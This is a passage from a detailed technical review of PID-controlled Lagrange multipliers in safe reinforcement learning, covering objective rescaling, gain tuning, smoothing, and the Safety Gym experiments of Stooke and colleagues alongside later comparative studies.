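A large λ also makes the policy gradient large. If the reward and cost gradients have equal length and λ is 50, their combination can be up to 51 times as long as the reward gradient alone, and a step that size could wreck the policy. Stooke and colleagues therefore maximise

(J − λJ_C) / (1 + λ).

For any given λ, dividing the objective by a positive number limits the size of the update steps without changing which policy is best. "Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" uses the same rescaling for its integral-only baselines, so the rescaling can't account for the difference between the two methods in its experiments.

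The rescaled objective is easier to read with u = λ/(1 + λ):

(1 − u)J − uJ_C.

The weights on reward and cost now sum to 1, so the combined gradient is never longer than the longer of the reward and cost gradients. At λ = 0, u is 0 and the agent learns only from reward. At λ = 1 the two objectives have equal weight, at λ = 3.65 cost has 78% of the weight, and at λ = 9 it has 90%.

As a side effect, the rescaling almost turns reward learning off when λ is high. Without it, the reward gradient keeps its full weight whatever λ is, and the cost gradient is added to it. With rescaling, a controller that swings between very low and very high λ therefore alternates between ignoring cost and ignoring reward, which fits the lower returns that Stooke and colleagues saw with a very large K_I.

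It also means the same change in λ matters less when λ is already high. Going from 0 to 1 raises u by 0.5, while going from 9 to 10 raises it by less than 0.01. Stooke and colleagues suggested having the controller set u directly, between 0 and 1, because the policy gradient is linear in u and control theory has more tools for systems that respond linearly to the control. They left testing this to future work.

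Later implementations have kept the division. *TCRL* (2026), which trains constrained policies to withstand attacks on their observations, uses a PID multiplier and divides the PPO loss by 1 + λ. FSRL, another safe reinforcement learning library, extends the division to several constraints. Each constraint has its own critic and PID controller, and the divisor is 1 plus the sum of the multipliers.

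### One multiplier update per batch

Stooke and colleagues updated λ once per batch, before the first of PPO's eight passes, and held it fixed for the rest.

The controller runs once per batch of new episodes because J_C changes only when the agent gathers them. Running it in each of eight passes over the same batch would add the same violation to I eight times, which is the same as multiplying K_I by eight. It would also make ∂ zero from the second pass onwards, because J_prev would equal J_C. The code would run without errors and look like a controller with a strong integral term and a K_D that has no effect.

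*PPO-EAL* (2026), which combines PPO with an augmented Lagrangian, also updates its multipliers once per batch, citing smoother and more stable convergence.

The order of the λ and policy updates also matters. The original algorithm updates λ from the latest cost before it updates the policy, so the policy responds to a violation in the same iteration. Belouadah and colleagues update λ after the policy, so their multiplier reflects each violation one iteration later. The delay does little harm in their method because the policy's objective also includes the current violation directly. With a PID controller, the objective has no such term, so the delay would offset part of the faster response that K_P and K_D provide.

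### The original scaling, smoothing and delay

The eight steps above leave out four settings that Stooke and colleagues used in their training runs:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost scaling | 1/10 |
| Exponential moving average (EMA), proportional signal | 0.95 |
| EMA, derivative signal | 0.9 |
| Interval for the derivative | 15 iterations |

The cost scaling is easy to overlook when copying gains. If the program divides both the costs and their limit by ten, the controller receives a violation of 20 as 2. The cost gradient also shrinks by a factor of ten, unless the program normalises the advantages. Someone who uses the published gains on unscaled costs could therefore make both λ and the cost gradient ten times as large, and the penalty up to 100 times as strong.

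An EMA coefficient of 0.95 keeps 95% of the old average at each iteration and takes 5% from the new measurement. This removes a lot of noise but also slows the proportional term. If the violation jumps from 0 to 20 and stays there, the smoothed value is 1 after one iteration and needs 14 iterations to pass 10, so the "immediate" response in the trace is gradual in practice. The integral uses the raw violation, at least in OmniSafe's code, because summing many measurements averages out much of their noise.

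The program smooths the derivative signal with a faster average, then compares the result with its value 15 iterations (about 200,000 environment steps) earlier, so that real changes stand out from the noise. OmniSafe does not divide the difference by the length of the interval. If the cost rises by 2 per iteration, ∂ settles at 30 instead of 2, so a K_D chosen for one-iteration differences would be 15 times too strong. The right amount of smoothing depends on how many episodes end in each batch and how much their costs vary.

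Smoothing and delay also prolong the start-up artefact. OmniSafe starts both the average and the stored history at zero, so the derivative compares the cost with zero until the delay interval has passed. With the original settings and a constant cost of 20, the false ∂ climbs to about 16 by iteration 15 and is still close to 2 at iteration 35. These 35 iterations are only about 1% of a run of 40 million steps, and the error is on the cautious side, but it penalises the agent for a rise in cost that did not happen. Filling the average and the history with the first measured cost removes the error.

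Restarting a run from a saved policy can bring the problem back. It also resets the integral term I to zero, which removes the long-run penalty. FSRL avoids this by saving each controller's state with the policy.

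## Choosing the gains and filters, and recognising bad ones

The PID update has more settings than the integral-only update. Not counting the cost limit, OmniSafe's integral-only class has four settings (an initial λ, a learning rate, an optimiser and an optional cap), and its PID class has ten (three gains, two smoothing coefficients, a derivative delay, an initial λ, a cap and two normalisation switches).

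Setting K_D to zero leaves fewer settings to tune, because the derivative's delay and smoothing coefficient then have no effect. The resulting proportional-integral (PI) controller needs only K_P and its smoothing coefficient in addition to the settings for the integral-only update. Stooke and colleagues used PI controllers in most of their experiments.

SafePO, the algorithm library that Ji and colleagues released with Safety-Gymnasium, sets K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01 for CPPO-PID. Its PPO-Lagrangian starts λ at 0.001 and uses a learning rate of 0.035. SafePO updates this λ with Adam, so the learning rate can't be reused as K_I in a PID controller. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a steady violation adds about 0.035 to λ per iteration whether it is 5 or 50. With K_I = 0.01, the PID integral term grows by 0.05 per iteration for a violation of 5 and by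 0.5 for a violation of 50.

### Does K_P make tuning easier or harder?

Stooke and colleagues tuned their gains by hand, although many formal tuning methods exist, and presented this as a sign that the controller is easy to use. This is weak evidence because they developed the controller themselves. Their sweeps over K_I are better evidence. Adding K_P reduced the total violation in all four environments at values of K_I below 0.1, so a poor choice of K_I does less harm when K_P damps the oscillation.

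*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* takes the opposite view, that PID performance is highly sensitive to the gains and that gains rarely transfer well between tasks. It cites general works on PID control as support. Its own sensitivity tests vary the gains of a rival controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), and compare the results with a single PID result for each algorithm. In one of these tests, raising an ADRC gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate during training from 20% to 70%, compared with 79% for PID. ADRC did better at every setting tried, but the test doesn't show how much better or worse PID would have done with different gains.

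Some indirect evidence suggests that gains transfer poorly between tasks. Ji and colleagues list one set of PID gains for all of SafePO's tasks. With those gains, CPPO-PID beat PPO-Lagrangian when a one-legged robot had to hop under a speed limit, with a return of 1,709 against 1,348, and both stayed within the cost limit of 25. On the navigation task CarGoal1, CPPO-PID did worse, with a return of 1 against 14.6 and a cost of 62 against 10. Belouadah and colleagues also found that CPPO-PID did well on most locomotion tasks but had low returns on navigation. These results are consistent with poor transfer, but only a run with retuned gains could show that the gains caused the poor results.

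Tuning can also be unsafe, because each trial trains a new agent, and an agent with bad gains may break the limit for a long time. Testing five values of K_I with four random seeds each takes 20 runs, which is no problem in a simulator but could wear out a physical robot.

### Gains have units

If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the penalty on cost must also be ten times larger to keep the same weight relative to the reward. The violations do not change, so, as Stooke and colleagues point out, K_P, K_I, K_D and the initial λ must all be ten times larger to give the same training run.

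The units of cost matter even more, because they affect both the λ required and the violations from which the controller computes it. If a designer switches a power constraint from watts to kilowatts, every cost becomes 1,000 times smaller. λ must then be 1,000 times larger to give the constraint the same weight against reward, and the controller must compute it from violations that are 1,000 times smaller, so the gains must grow by a factor of a million. In general, multiplying rewards by ρ and costs by c requires multiplying the gains by ρ/c².

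The ratio K_P/K_I stays the same under any change of units. It is the number of iterations a constant violation must last before the integral term matches the proportional term. The ratio is 10 in SafePO's defaults and 100 in the PointGoal1 test described below, so these two controllers differ by more than a change of units.

The right scale can also change within a run because, as Stooke and colleagues note, the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably as the agent learns. For example, if an agent suddenly found a way to earn much more reward, enforcing the limit might require a larger λ, and gains that had worked until then could be too low.

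### Balancing the reward and cost gradients

Stooke and colleagues proposed to remove the reward scale by rescaling the cost gradient. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows

(1 − u)∇J − uβ∇J_C, where β = |∇J| / |∇J_C|.

The factor β gives the reward and cost gradients equal length before the controller weights them, so at λ = 1 they contribute equally, whatever the units of reward.

This also determines where λ should settle. At a solution where the limit binds, the reward and cost terms cancel, so ∇J = λβ∇J_C. Taking lengths on both sides gives |∇J| = λ|∇J|, so λ = 1. This makes 1 a natural choice for the initial λ, although Stooke and colleagues started from 0 in their experiments.

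Balancing was tested in PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using a PI controller with K_I = 0.001, K_P = 0.1 and a cost limit of 25. Without balancing, the three runs differed greatly. The run with tenfold rewards behaved as if its gains had been divided by 10, and its λ had not reached its full value when training ended. With balancing, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical at all three reward scales.

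Integral-only runs directly supported the scaling rule. Without balancing, the dynamics were the same for K_I = 0.1 with rewards multiplied by 10, K_I = 0.01 with normal rewards, and K_I = 0.001 with rewards divided by 10. Balancing also made the curves roughly agree in DoggoGoal2, a much harder task.

Each of these tests rescaled the rewards of a single environment. They show that balancing removes the effect of reward units, but not that the same gains will work in another task, where the policy may respond at a different speed and the cost estimates may be noisier. Balancing also leaves the units of cost in Δ, so switching from watts to kilowatts would still require gains 1,000 times larger.

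The ratio takes little extra computation because the algorithm already has both gradients, but it is noisy. Stooke and colleagues smoothed it with an EMA coefficient of 0.9, which adds another setting. β can also become huge when the agent rarely incurs cost and ∇J_C almost vanishes, so a cap on β would be sensible.

The length of a gradient may not reflect how much it changes the agent's behaviour. Stooke and colleagues therefore tried a second version of β based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one policy's action probabilities differ from another's. It compares how much the policy would change under a reward-only update and under a cost-only update. This version worked, but its curves were less uniform than those of the gradient-length version. The researchers also suggested normalising rewards and costs with running statistics as an alternative to investigate.

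### An order for tuning

Stooke and colleagues give no procedure for finding the gains. The tuning order below is inferred from their results, the notes of Ji and colleagues, and the oscillator equations, and it is untested as a whole.

1. Normalise the costs. Stooke and colleagues divided theirs by 10. Dividing the violation by the cost limit is a further step that no source tests. A cost of 40 against a limit of 25 then gives the controller 0.6 instead of 15, and a K_P of 0.1 becomes 2.5 for the same effect. This fails for a limit of zero. Gradient balancing, if the program has it, belongs here too, because it changes what λ means.
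2. Find a workable K_I with K_P and K_D at zero. The integral has to come first because it alone can hold λ up once the violation has gone, and Centorrino and colleagues require a strictly positive K_I for that reason. Values a factor of ten apart are close enough for a first search. λ should reach a useful size early in the run without jumping between extremes. Swings in the cost are acceptable at this stage, and their period is useful in the next step.
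3. Raise K_P until the swings stop. Stooke and colleagues showed that K_P damps them over a wide range of K_I. Stopping at that point is an inference from the equations, in which a higher K_P only slows the response.
4. If λ jitters from one iteration to the next, lengthen the smoothing. Stooke and colleagues smoothed their signals for this reason, but the trade-off described below is a calculation.
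5. Add K_D only if the first overshoot matters, as it might on a physical robot. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments the derivative term removed overshoot that PI control had left. Leaving it until last is an inference, based on how strongly it amplifies noise.

Each candidate setting needs to be run with several random seeds and scored on both final return and the cost figure of merit. Tuning only for low violation would favour gains so high that the agent learns nothing.

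### Starting values for K_P and K_D

The one-parameter oscillator gives a first guess for K_P. Under integral-only control with little damping, the swings have a period of P = 2π/√K_I. Critical damping requires a + K_P = 2√K_I, and if the objective's own curvature a is small, this becomes

K_P ≈ K_I × P/π.

In this form the rule doesn't depend on units or on how strongly the cost responds to the policy, because the measured period already reflects both. If K_I = 0.001 and the cost oscillates with a period of 300 iterations, K_P should be about 0.1. Smoothing delay, the floor at zero and the policy optimiser's momentum all make the rule less accurate, so the result is only a starting point for the search.

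For K_D, it helps to rewrite the sum of the two faster terms:

K_PΔ + K_D∂ = K_P(Δ + (K_D/K_P)∂).

If ∂ is the rise per iteration, the bracket is the violation projected K_D/K_P iterations ahead. With SafePO's defaults, the projection is a tenth of an iteration ahead. Even if ∂ covers 15 iterations, as in the original experiments, the projection is only 1.5 iterations ahead. A derivative term that small will do little to prevent overshoot. Projecting ten iterations ahead requires a much larger K_D.

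### How much smoothing is too much?

If single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the average of 13 episodes has a standard deviation of about 11. With K_P = 0.1, this noise alone moves λ by about 1.1. An EMA coefficient of 0.95 reduces that movement to about 0.18.

Smoothing also delays the signal. K_P damps an oscillation only through the part of its signal that moves in step with the cost, while the part that lags behind acts like extra integral gain. The table is calculated from the EMA formula and assumes that the noise is independent between iterations. Its last two columns give the share of K_P's damping that remains after smoothing.

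| EMA coefficient | Average delay, in iterations | Noise left | Damping left, 300-iteration swings | Damping left, 60-iteration swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% | 99% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 23% | 96% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 16% | 86% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 7% | 19% | 1% |

The original coefficient of 0.95 therefore suits slow swings but removes most of the effect of K_P when the swings last 60 iterations. Raising K_I shortens the period, so a coefficient that worked with K_I = 0.001 may be much too high with K_I = 0.03, where the model predicts swings about 5.5 times faster.

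Doubling the number of episodes per batch also cuts the noise by about 29%, but the controller then updates half as often for the same amount of experience.

### Reading the cost and λ curves

Ji and colleagues describe what happens when each setting is too high or too low, but only qualitatively. They warn that λ can oscillate when the learning rate, K_P or K_D is too high. The equations and the original experiments show that λ also keeps oscillating when K_P is too low. The speed of the oscillation usually distinguishes these causes, so it helps to plot the raw λ as well as a smoothed curve, and to plot the three PID terms separately.

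| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and λ swing slowly, with λ about a quarter-cycle behind | K_P too low for this K_I | Raise K_P | Stooke and colleagues |
| λ jitters between iterations while the average cost is steady | K_P or K_D amplifies noise | Lengthen the smoothing, then lower the gain | Cause from Ji and colleagues; remedy inferred |
| Cost stays above the limit while λ creeps upwards | Gains too low, or rewards too large for them | Raise K_I and K_P, or balance the gradients | Ji and colleagues; Stooke and colleagues |
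| λ jumps between very low and very high values, and return is poor | K_I too high | Lower K_I | Stooke and colleagues |
| Cost stays far below the limit long after a violation, while λ falls slowly | The integral grew too large | Lower K_I, or stop the integral growing while λ is at its cap | Cause from Ji and colleagues; remedy inferred |
| Cost settles at a steady level above the limit | λ is at its cap, or the integral leaks | Raise the cap, or restore the full integral | Inferred |
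| Cost is low from the start and the agent barely learns the task | Initial λ too high | Lower it | Ji and colleagues |
| Cost passes the limit once by a wide margin, then settles | No response to the rise before the limit | Raise K_D | Stooke and colleagues |
| Raising K_P no longer reduces the swings | Smoothing delay too long for their period | Shorten the smoothing | Inferred |

The sources appear to disagree about whether a fast integral term worsens oscillation. Ji and colleagues warn that a high learning rate for λ causes excessive oscillation, whereas Stooke and colleagues saw the swings in cost shrink as K_I rose. This is partly because Stooke and colleagues' fastest setting steadied the cost but not λ. SafePO's use of Adam may explain the rest. Adam's steps don't shrink in proportion to the gap as the cost nears the limit, and Adam adds momentum, which Sohrabi and colleagues found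 to fail in Lagrangian optimisation.

To check whether the controller is causing the cost to oscillate, one can fix λ at its average from late in the run and train again. If the cost still oscillates, the cause is the policy's own training, and no choice of gains will remove the oscillation.

### A leaky integral can leave a permanent violation

An integral that grows too large early in training is a common problem when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) deals with it by replacing the running sum with a weighted average:

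I ← I + w(Δ − I).

This keeps I from growing beyond the largest recent violations, but the integral can no longer hold λ positive once the violation settles at zero, which is what makes it useful. If the violation stays constant at Δ, I settles at Δ and λ settles at (K_P + K_I)Δ. With K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, a task that needs λ = 1 would end up about 9 above the limit and stay there. Larger gains reduce this violation but don't eliminate it. Capping the sum, or using a smaller K_I, limits the early growth without this side effect, as long as the cap is high enough to allow the λ the task needs.

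### Gains that adjust during training

Some later methods change the controller's settings while the agent learns. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, start with a policy trained on a fixed dataset and then improve it through live interaction. The right initial λ is hard to guess here. In BallCircle, a simulated task in which a ball earns reward for circling, a suitable λ was about 1,500 for offline training but 0.65 online.

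Marvel, a method from Chen and colleagues, adapts the three gains instead of searching for the right starting multiplier. It uses a short buffer of smoothed recent costs and keeps each gain between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value. The experimenter still has to choose the initial gains, and Marvel can't correct a choice that is wrong by a factor of 100. Chen and colleagues report better results than related methods, but Marvel also corrects the pretrained critics before live training begins, so these results don't measure the benefit of adaptive gains alone.

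Another approach, the adaptive primal-dual method published in 2024, leaves the gains alone and adjusts the policy's learning rate according to λ. Belouadah and colleagues note that this method introduces more hyperparameters to tune. ADRC estimates a safe minimum for one of its gains from the observed costs, but the user still has to set others.

Changing K_I during a run, by hand or automatically, makes the integral term jump if the stored integral I is left as it was. If I = 500 and K_I rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the term goes from 5 to 10 at once, although the agent's behaviour has not changed. Halving I at the same moment prevents the jump. Storing the running sum of K_IΔ instead of the sum of Δ also prevents it, because a new K_I then affects only later violations.

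## The original Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller by training agents on four Safety Gym tasks at a wide range of gains, with and without a proportional term. They set K_D to zero in these main sweeps, which therefore tested PI control. They tested the derivative term in a handful of separate runs.

### The agent, the tasks and the gains

Stooke and colleagues used PPO to train agents with recurrent policies. Each policy passed its observations, including coarse, lidar-like readings of hazard locations, through two layers of 512 units and then an LSTM, which carries information from one time step to the next. Memory may well help a robot that senses its surroundings this crudely, but they did not test policies without memory for comparison. Every agent started from random weights, so none began with a safe policy.

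| Task | Cost limit | Unsafe steps allowed | Steps per run | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 2.5% | 24 million | 1,800 |
| CarButton1 | 50 | 5% | 18 million | 1,350 |
| DoggoGoal2 | 50 | 5% | 100 million | 7,500 |
| DoggoButton1 | 200 | 20% | 50 million | 3,800 |

The last two columns are approximate. The step counts come from the axes of the learning curves in Achiam's thesis, which repeats the study. Each iteration takes 13,312 steps.

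On each task, the researchers tried every combination of K_I = 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with K_P = 0, 0.25 and 1, running each setting four times, for a total of 240 runs. The integral-only baseline (K_P = 0) had the same network, PPO settings and choice of K_I as the PI controller, which makes the comparison fairer than some in reinforcement learning. In his closing chapter, Achiam recounts how the apparent gains of several newer exploration methods vanished when another group compared them on nearly equal terms.

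The limits also forced a trade-off between reward and cost. Unconstrained PPO earned more reward but exceeded every limit. In CarButton1, the axis for its cost has to extend to 250, five times the limit.

The choice of tasks is harder to judge. The four tasks cover all three robots but leave out Push, and only DoggoGoal2 is at level 2. Achiam recommends six environments to researchers who can't run all 18, and PointGoal1 is the only one of the four among them.

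### Adding up the violations

To score a whole training run, Stooke and colleagues defined the cost figure of merit:

C_FOM = Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d)₊

Here π_k is the policy at iteration k. The program estimates J_C from the training episodes, without a separate evaluation. Lower values are better.

A run with a cost of 240 in half its iterations and 160 in the other half meets a limit of 200 on average. But its figure of merit grows by 40 in every iteration over the limit and never decreases, so it reaches 20,000 after 1,000 iterations.

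The figure is only meaningful within one task and training set-up, because it grows with the number of iterations. Noise also inflates it. If the true cost is exactly at the limit and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10, the overestimates alone add about 4 per iteration. To score zero, a controller therefore has to keep the cost well below the limit rather than at it.

The units are also unclear. The axis for DoggoGoal2 runs to 3,000, which over 7,500 iterations is an average excess of 0.4 per episode. If the plotted sums use costs divided by ten, as the controller does, the average excess is 4. The second reading seems more likely, since an excess of 0.4 would be smaller than the noise in most cost estimates, but Stooke and colleagues do not say whether they divided the plotted costs.

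### What the proportional term changed

The clearest demonstration is in DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.01, where both cost and return oscillated under the integral-only update. Setting K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits tested (50, 100, 150 and 200). These are individual runs, one per limit and controller, so they give little information about variation between seeds. But the same two gains worked across a fourfold range of limits, so the damping can't be explained by a value of K_P that happened to suit one limit.

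In the DoggoGoal2 sweep with K_P = 0, raising K_I made the swings in cost smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the largest values of K_I also lowered the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation fell to the noise floor for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1. Of the five K_I values tested, only 0.001 and 0.01 meet both conditions. These differ by a factor of ten, so K_I is still fairly easy to tune by hand.

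When K_I was below 0.1, adding K_P lowered the figure of merit on all four tasks. Above that value, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. This roughly matches the oscillator model, in which the damping ratio falls with the square root of K_I, so a fixed K_P has less effect as K_I rises.

The improvements at the bottom of the K_I range are less impressive than they look, because integral control alone does almost nothing there. If the cost in CarButton1 stays at 100, twice the limit, the controller receives a violation of 5 after costs are divided by ten. With K_I = 0.0001, this adds 0.0005 to λ per iteration, so λ would reach only 0.68 after all 1,350 iterations. A proportional term with K_P = 1 contributes 5 as soon as the smoothed violation reaches its full value. Almost any faster response would have done better at this setting, so the comparisons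 at K_I = 0.001 and 0.01 are much more informative.

### Return against violation

An agent that does nothing can easily get a low figure of merit, so Stooke and colleagues plotted final return against the figure of merit for DoggoGoal2, with one point for each setting of K_I and K_P. The Pareto frontier consists of the points that no other point beats on both measures. PI control extended this frontier into a region of high return and low violation that none of the integral-only settings reached.

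This is the most important result in the study because it separates better control from mere caution, but it comes from one task. The plot shows five settings for integral-only control and ten for PI control, which gives PI more chances to do well. The K_I values are also a factor of ten apart. The integral-only oscillations fade as K_I rises, but the return drops at the top of the range, so a value such as 0.03 might have been a better compromise than any of the five. A finer sweep could narrow the gap, though integral-only control would have to improve a lot between two neighbouring settings to close it.

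### Why a fast integral is not enough

If a large K_I removes the oscillation by itself, the proportional term might seem unnecessary. The researchers looked into this in DoggoButton1, at a limit of 200, with three controllers over 40 million steps:

- The integral-only update with K_I = 0.001 let the cost oscillate.
- A PI controller with the same K_I damped most of the oscillation and kept the return high.
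- The integral-only update with K_I = 0.1 removed the oscillation completely, but the agent ended up with a lower return.

Stooke and colleagues plotted the multiplier λ over the first 500 iterations, without smoothing, as u = λ/(1 + λ), the share of the weight given to cost. Under fast integral control, u jumped between its extremes, but under PI control it stayed relatively steady despite the noise.

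Such jumps are unsurprising given the arithmetic. If the cost is 50 above the limit, the controller receives 5, and with K_I = 0.1, λ rises by 0.5 per iteration. Starting from zero, λ reaches 9 after 18 iterations, and cost then has 90% of the weight. With K_I = 0.001, λ reaches 0.09 after 18 iterations, and cost has 8% of the weight.

A multiplier that alternates between the extremes can have the same average weight as a steady one, and the cost curve may look just as good. But the agent improves its reward only in bursts, and the cost-only updates in between may undo some of what it learned. With PI control, the agent can learn from reward at every iteration, a property the researchers called control efficiency.

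Stooke and colleagues write that the lower return "appears to result from wildly fluctuating control", but their figure caption states this as fact. The hedge seems right, because raising K_I a hundredfold changes the whole course of training, not only the size of the jumps. They do not report a run with λ fixed at the fast run's average, which could test the explanation. If the return recovered in that run, the jumps would be the cause.

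The result changes how the sweeps should be read. Someone who cares only about constraint violations could raise K_I and leave K_P at zero, but the proportional term is useful when task performance also matters.

### Tests of the derivative term

The derivative tests cover the first approach to the limit, when the integral term has no past violations to accumulate. In DoggoButton1, again at a limit of 200, adding K_D removed the overshoot from both an integral-only and a PI controller, and slowed the rise in cost before it reached the limit. Stooke and colleagues consider this useful when people monitor a learning system, presumably because a gradual rise leaves more time to step in.

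Two further tests raised the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. With derivative control, the cost rose to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less.

In PointGoal1, a policy with a cost of 10 is suddenly 25 below the limit of 35. The controller receives an input of −2.5, and with K_I = 1, the integral term falls by 2.5 per iteration, so the penalty can vanish almost at once. The cost can then rise unpenalized until it crosses 35. A derivative term brings back a penalty as the cost rises. If the smoothed cost rises by 10 over the 15-iteration interval, the controller receives an input of 1. With K_D = 5, this gives a λ of 5, and cost gets 83% of the weight while it is still below the limit.

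The gains in these tests appear as labels on the plots in Achiam's thesis:

| Task | K_I | K_P | K_D values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoggoButton1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 4, 5 |
| DoggoButton1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 2, 4 |
| PointGoal1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 5 |
| CarButton1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 5 |

The derivative tests all use K_I = 1, the top of the range in the sweeps and well above the values that kept returns high. They show that a derivative term can remove the overshoot left by a very fast integral term, but not whether it helps at K_I = 0.001 or 0.01, where most people would want to run the controller. The plots cover only about 12 million steps, and the researchers don't discuss whether the slower rise in cost limited the return or state how many runs the curves represent.

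An experimenter who plans to relax a limit could raise it in small steps instead of using a derivative term. K_D is easier to justify when the constraint cost rises unexpectedly, such as when an agent discovers a faster but riskier way to move.

### The state-of-the-art claim

In 2020, when OpenAI's Safety Gym suite was less than a year old, Stooke and colleagues described the DoggoGoal2 frontier as a new state of the art on the benchmark. The existing baselines, from Ray and colleagues, included only three constrained algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization.

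The two sets of runs also differ in much more than the multiplier:

| | Benchmark runs | PID study |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Two layers of 256 units, no memory | Two layers of 512 units and an LSTM |
| Cost limit | 25 everywhere | 25, 50 or 200 in the main sweeps |
| Steps per batch | 30,000, or 60,000 for Doggo | 13,312 |
| Runs per setting | 3 | 4 |

These differences probably matter a great deal for Doggo. Achiam reports that in the benchmark's six Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian achieved practically none of unconstrained PPO's return, and TRPO-Lagrangian achieved about 5%. He concluded that constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion. In the PID study's DoggoGoal2 plot, the return axis runs from about 8 to 14, even with the integral-only settings included, so the study's baseline could already walk to goals without a proportional term. Some of the progress over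 the benchmark must have come from the larger recurrent network, the looser limit or other training choices.

The comparison with the integral-only runs inside the study doesn't have this problem, and it deserves more weight than the headline claim.

### Missing numbers and missing baselines

Stooke and colleagues present nearly all their results as curves and scatter plots. They give no table of returns or violations and no percentage reduction in the figure of merit, which they plot on logarithmic axes, so a reader can see that one curve is lower but can only estimate by how much. Achiam's thesis, published a year later, has no such table either. The paper's captions also omit the gains used in the opening comparison of oscillating and damped runs, and the K_P of the PI controller in the control-efficiency test.

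In the thesis, Achiam acknowledges that a quadratic penalty already gives PI control of the multiplier, and he presents the derivative term as the step beyond it. This makes the lack of a quadratic-penalty baseline more noticeable, because the experiments show that PI control beats integral-only control but not that it beats this older way of getting much the same damping. There is less evidence for the derivative term, which is the more novel part.

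The experiments used only PPO as the base algorithm. How well a given K_P damps cost oscillations depends on how quickly the policy responds to λ, and an algorithm that learns from a large replay buffer might respond quite differently.

Achiam considers Safety Gym useful for checking whether a learning procedure is well designed, but not for judging whether a system is safe to deploy, because the benchmark's hazards are crude stand-ins for real ones. He also argues that oscillation rules out the integral-only method when the limit is the margin before a catastrophe that must not happen even once. The PI controllers in these experiments would also fail that standard, because they reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

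## Later comparisons by other groups

Other groups have since compared PID and integral-only multipliers on newer benchmarks. PID control often makes cost steadier during training, but it doesn't reliably produce a safer or more capable final policy. Much of the disagreement between their results comes from how each group measured violations and chose the gains.

### What a fair comparison needs to report

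A fair comparison gives the peak cost, the share of iterations above the limit, the total violation over training, and the final policy's cost and return. Any one of these can mislead by itself. The table shows three invented runs of 1,000 iterations with a cost limit of 25.

| Run | Mean cost | Peak cost | Share over the limit | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 25 | 25 | 25 | 0% | 0 |
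| Steady at 26 | 26 | 26 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Swings between 5 and 45 | 25 | 45 | 50% | about 6,400 |

The mean does not distinguish the first run from the third. The second run is the worst by share over the limit, although it barely exceeds the limit.

Most published tables give only averages from the end of training, which can hide large swings. Suppose ten runs all swing between 5 and 45 around a limit of 25, with a period of 300 iterations, and researchers average the last 88 iterations of each. A single run's average can fall anywhere from 8 to 42, depending on where in the cycle training stops. If the runs stop at random points, their errors mostly cancel, and the overall mean is typically only about 4 away from the limit. The method then appears to stay close to the limit, and the only sign of the swings is a standard deviation of about 12 between runs.

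A fair comparison also requires equal tuning effort for both methods. Searching over one method's settings while leaving the other at its defaults can by itself determine which performs better.

### Fixed, integral-only and PI multipliers on eight tasks

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the multiplier itself. The paper's first version covers four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push, all at level 1) with the Point robot, a cost limit of 25 and ten seeds. According to its abstract, PID control can reduce the oscillation of automatic multiplier updates, but needs careful tuning to perform consistently better.

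In March 2026, Spoor and colleagues revised the study under the title *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They added four velocity tasks, in which a robot must run forwards without breaking a speed limit. They also tested a second cost limit on every task, 10 for the navigation tasks and 400 for the velocity tasks. All the main runs used PPO and lasted 35 million steps, or 1,750 multiplier updates.

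To find the Lagrange multiplier λ each task needs, one group trained agents with λ fixed at 25 values between 0.1 and 10. For each task, they plotted final return and cost against λ and looked for the value at which cost crossed the limit. At a cost limit of 25, the right λ ranged from 0.73 in PointPush1 to 4.33 in PointButton1. Tightening PointButton1's limit to 10 raised its λ to 7.95, and loosening Hopper's limit to 400 lowered Hopper's λ to 0.07.

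This range is surprising because all the runs balanced the reward and cost gradients, which in theory should bring λ close to 1 at any solution where the limit binds. That argument assumes exact gradients. Noise makes a measured gradient longer, so if the cost gradient is noisier than the reward gradient, the balancing factor is too small and λ must be larger to compensate. This probably explains part of the spread. Starting λ at 1 is still reasonable, but the controller may have to move it far from that value.

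They then compared the best fixed λ with an integral-only update and a PI controller. The table gives their results for the velocity tasks, as average return with average cost in brackets, over the last 5% of training.

| Task | Cost limit | Fixed λ | Integral-only | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
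| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (428.9) | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,713 (347.5) |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410.2) | 3,400 (381.7) | 4,089 (417.8) |
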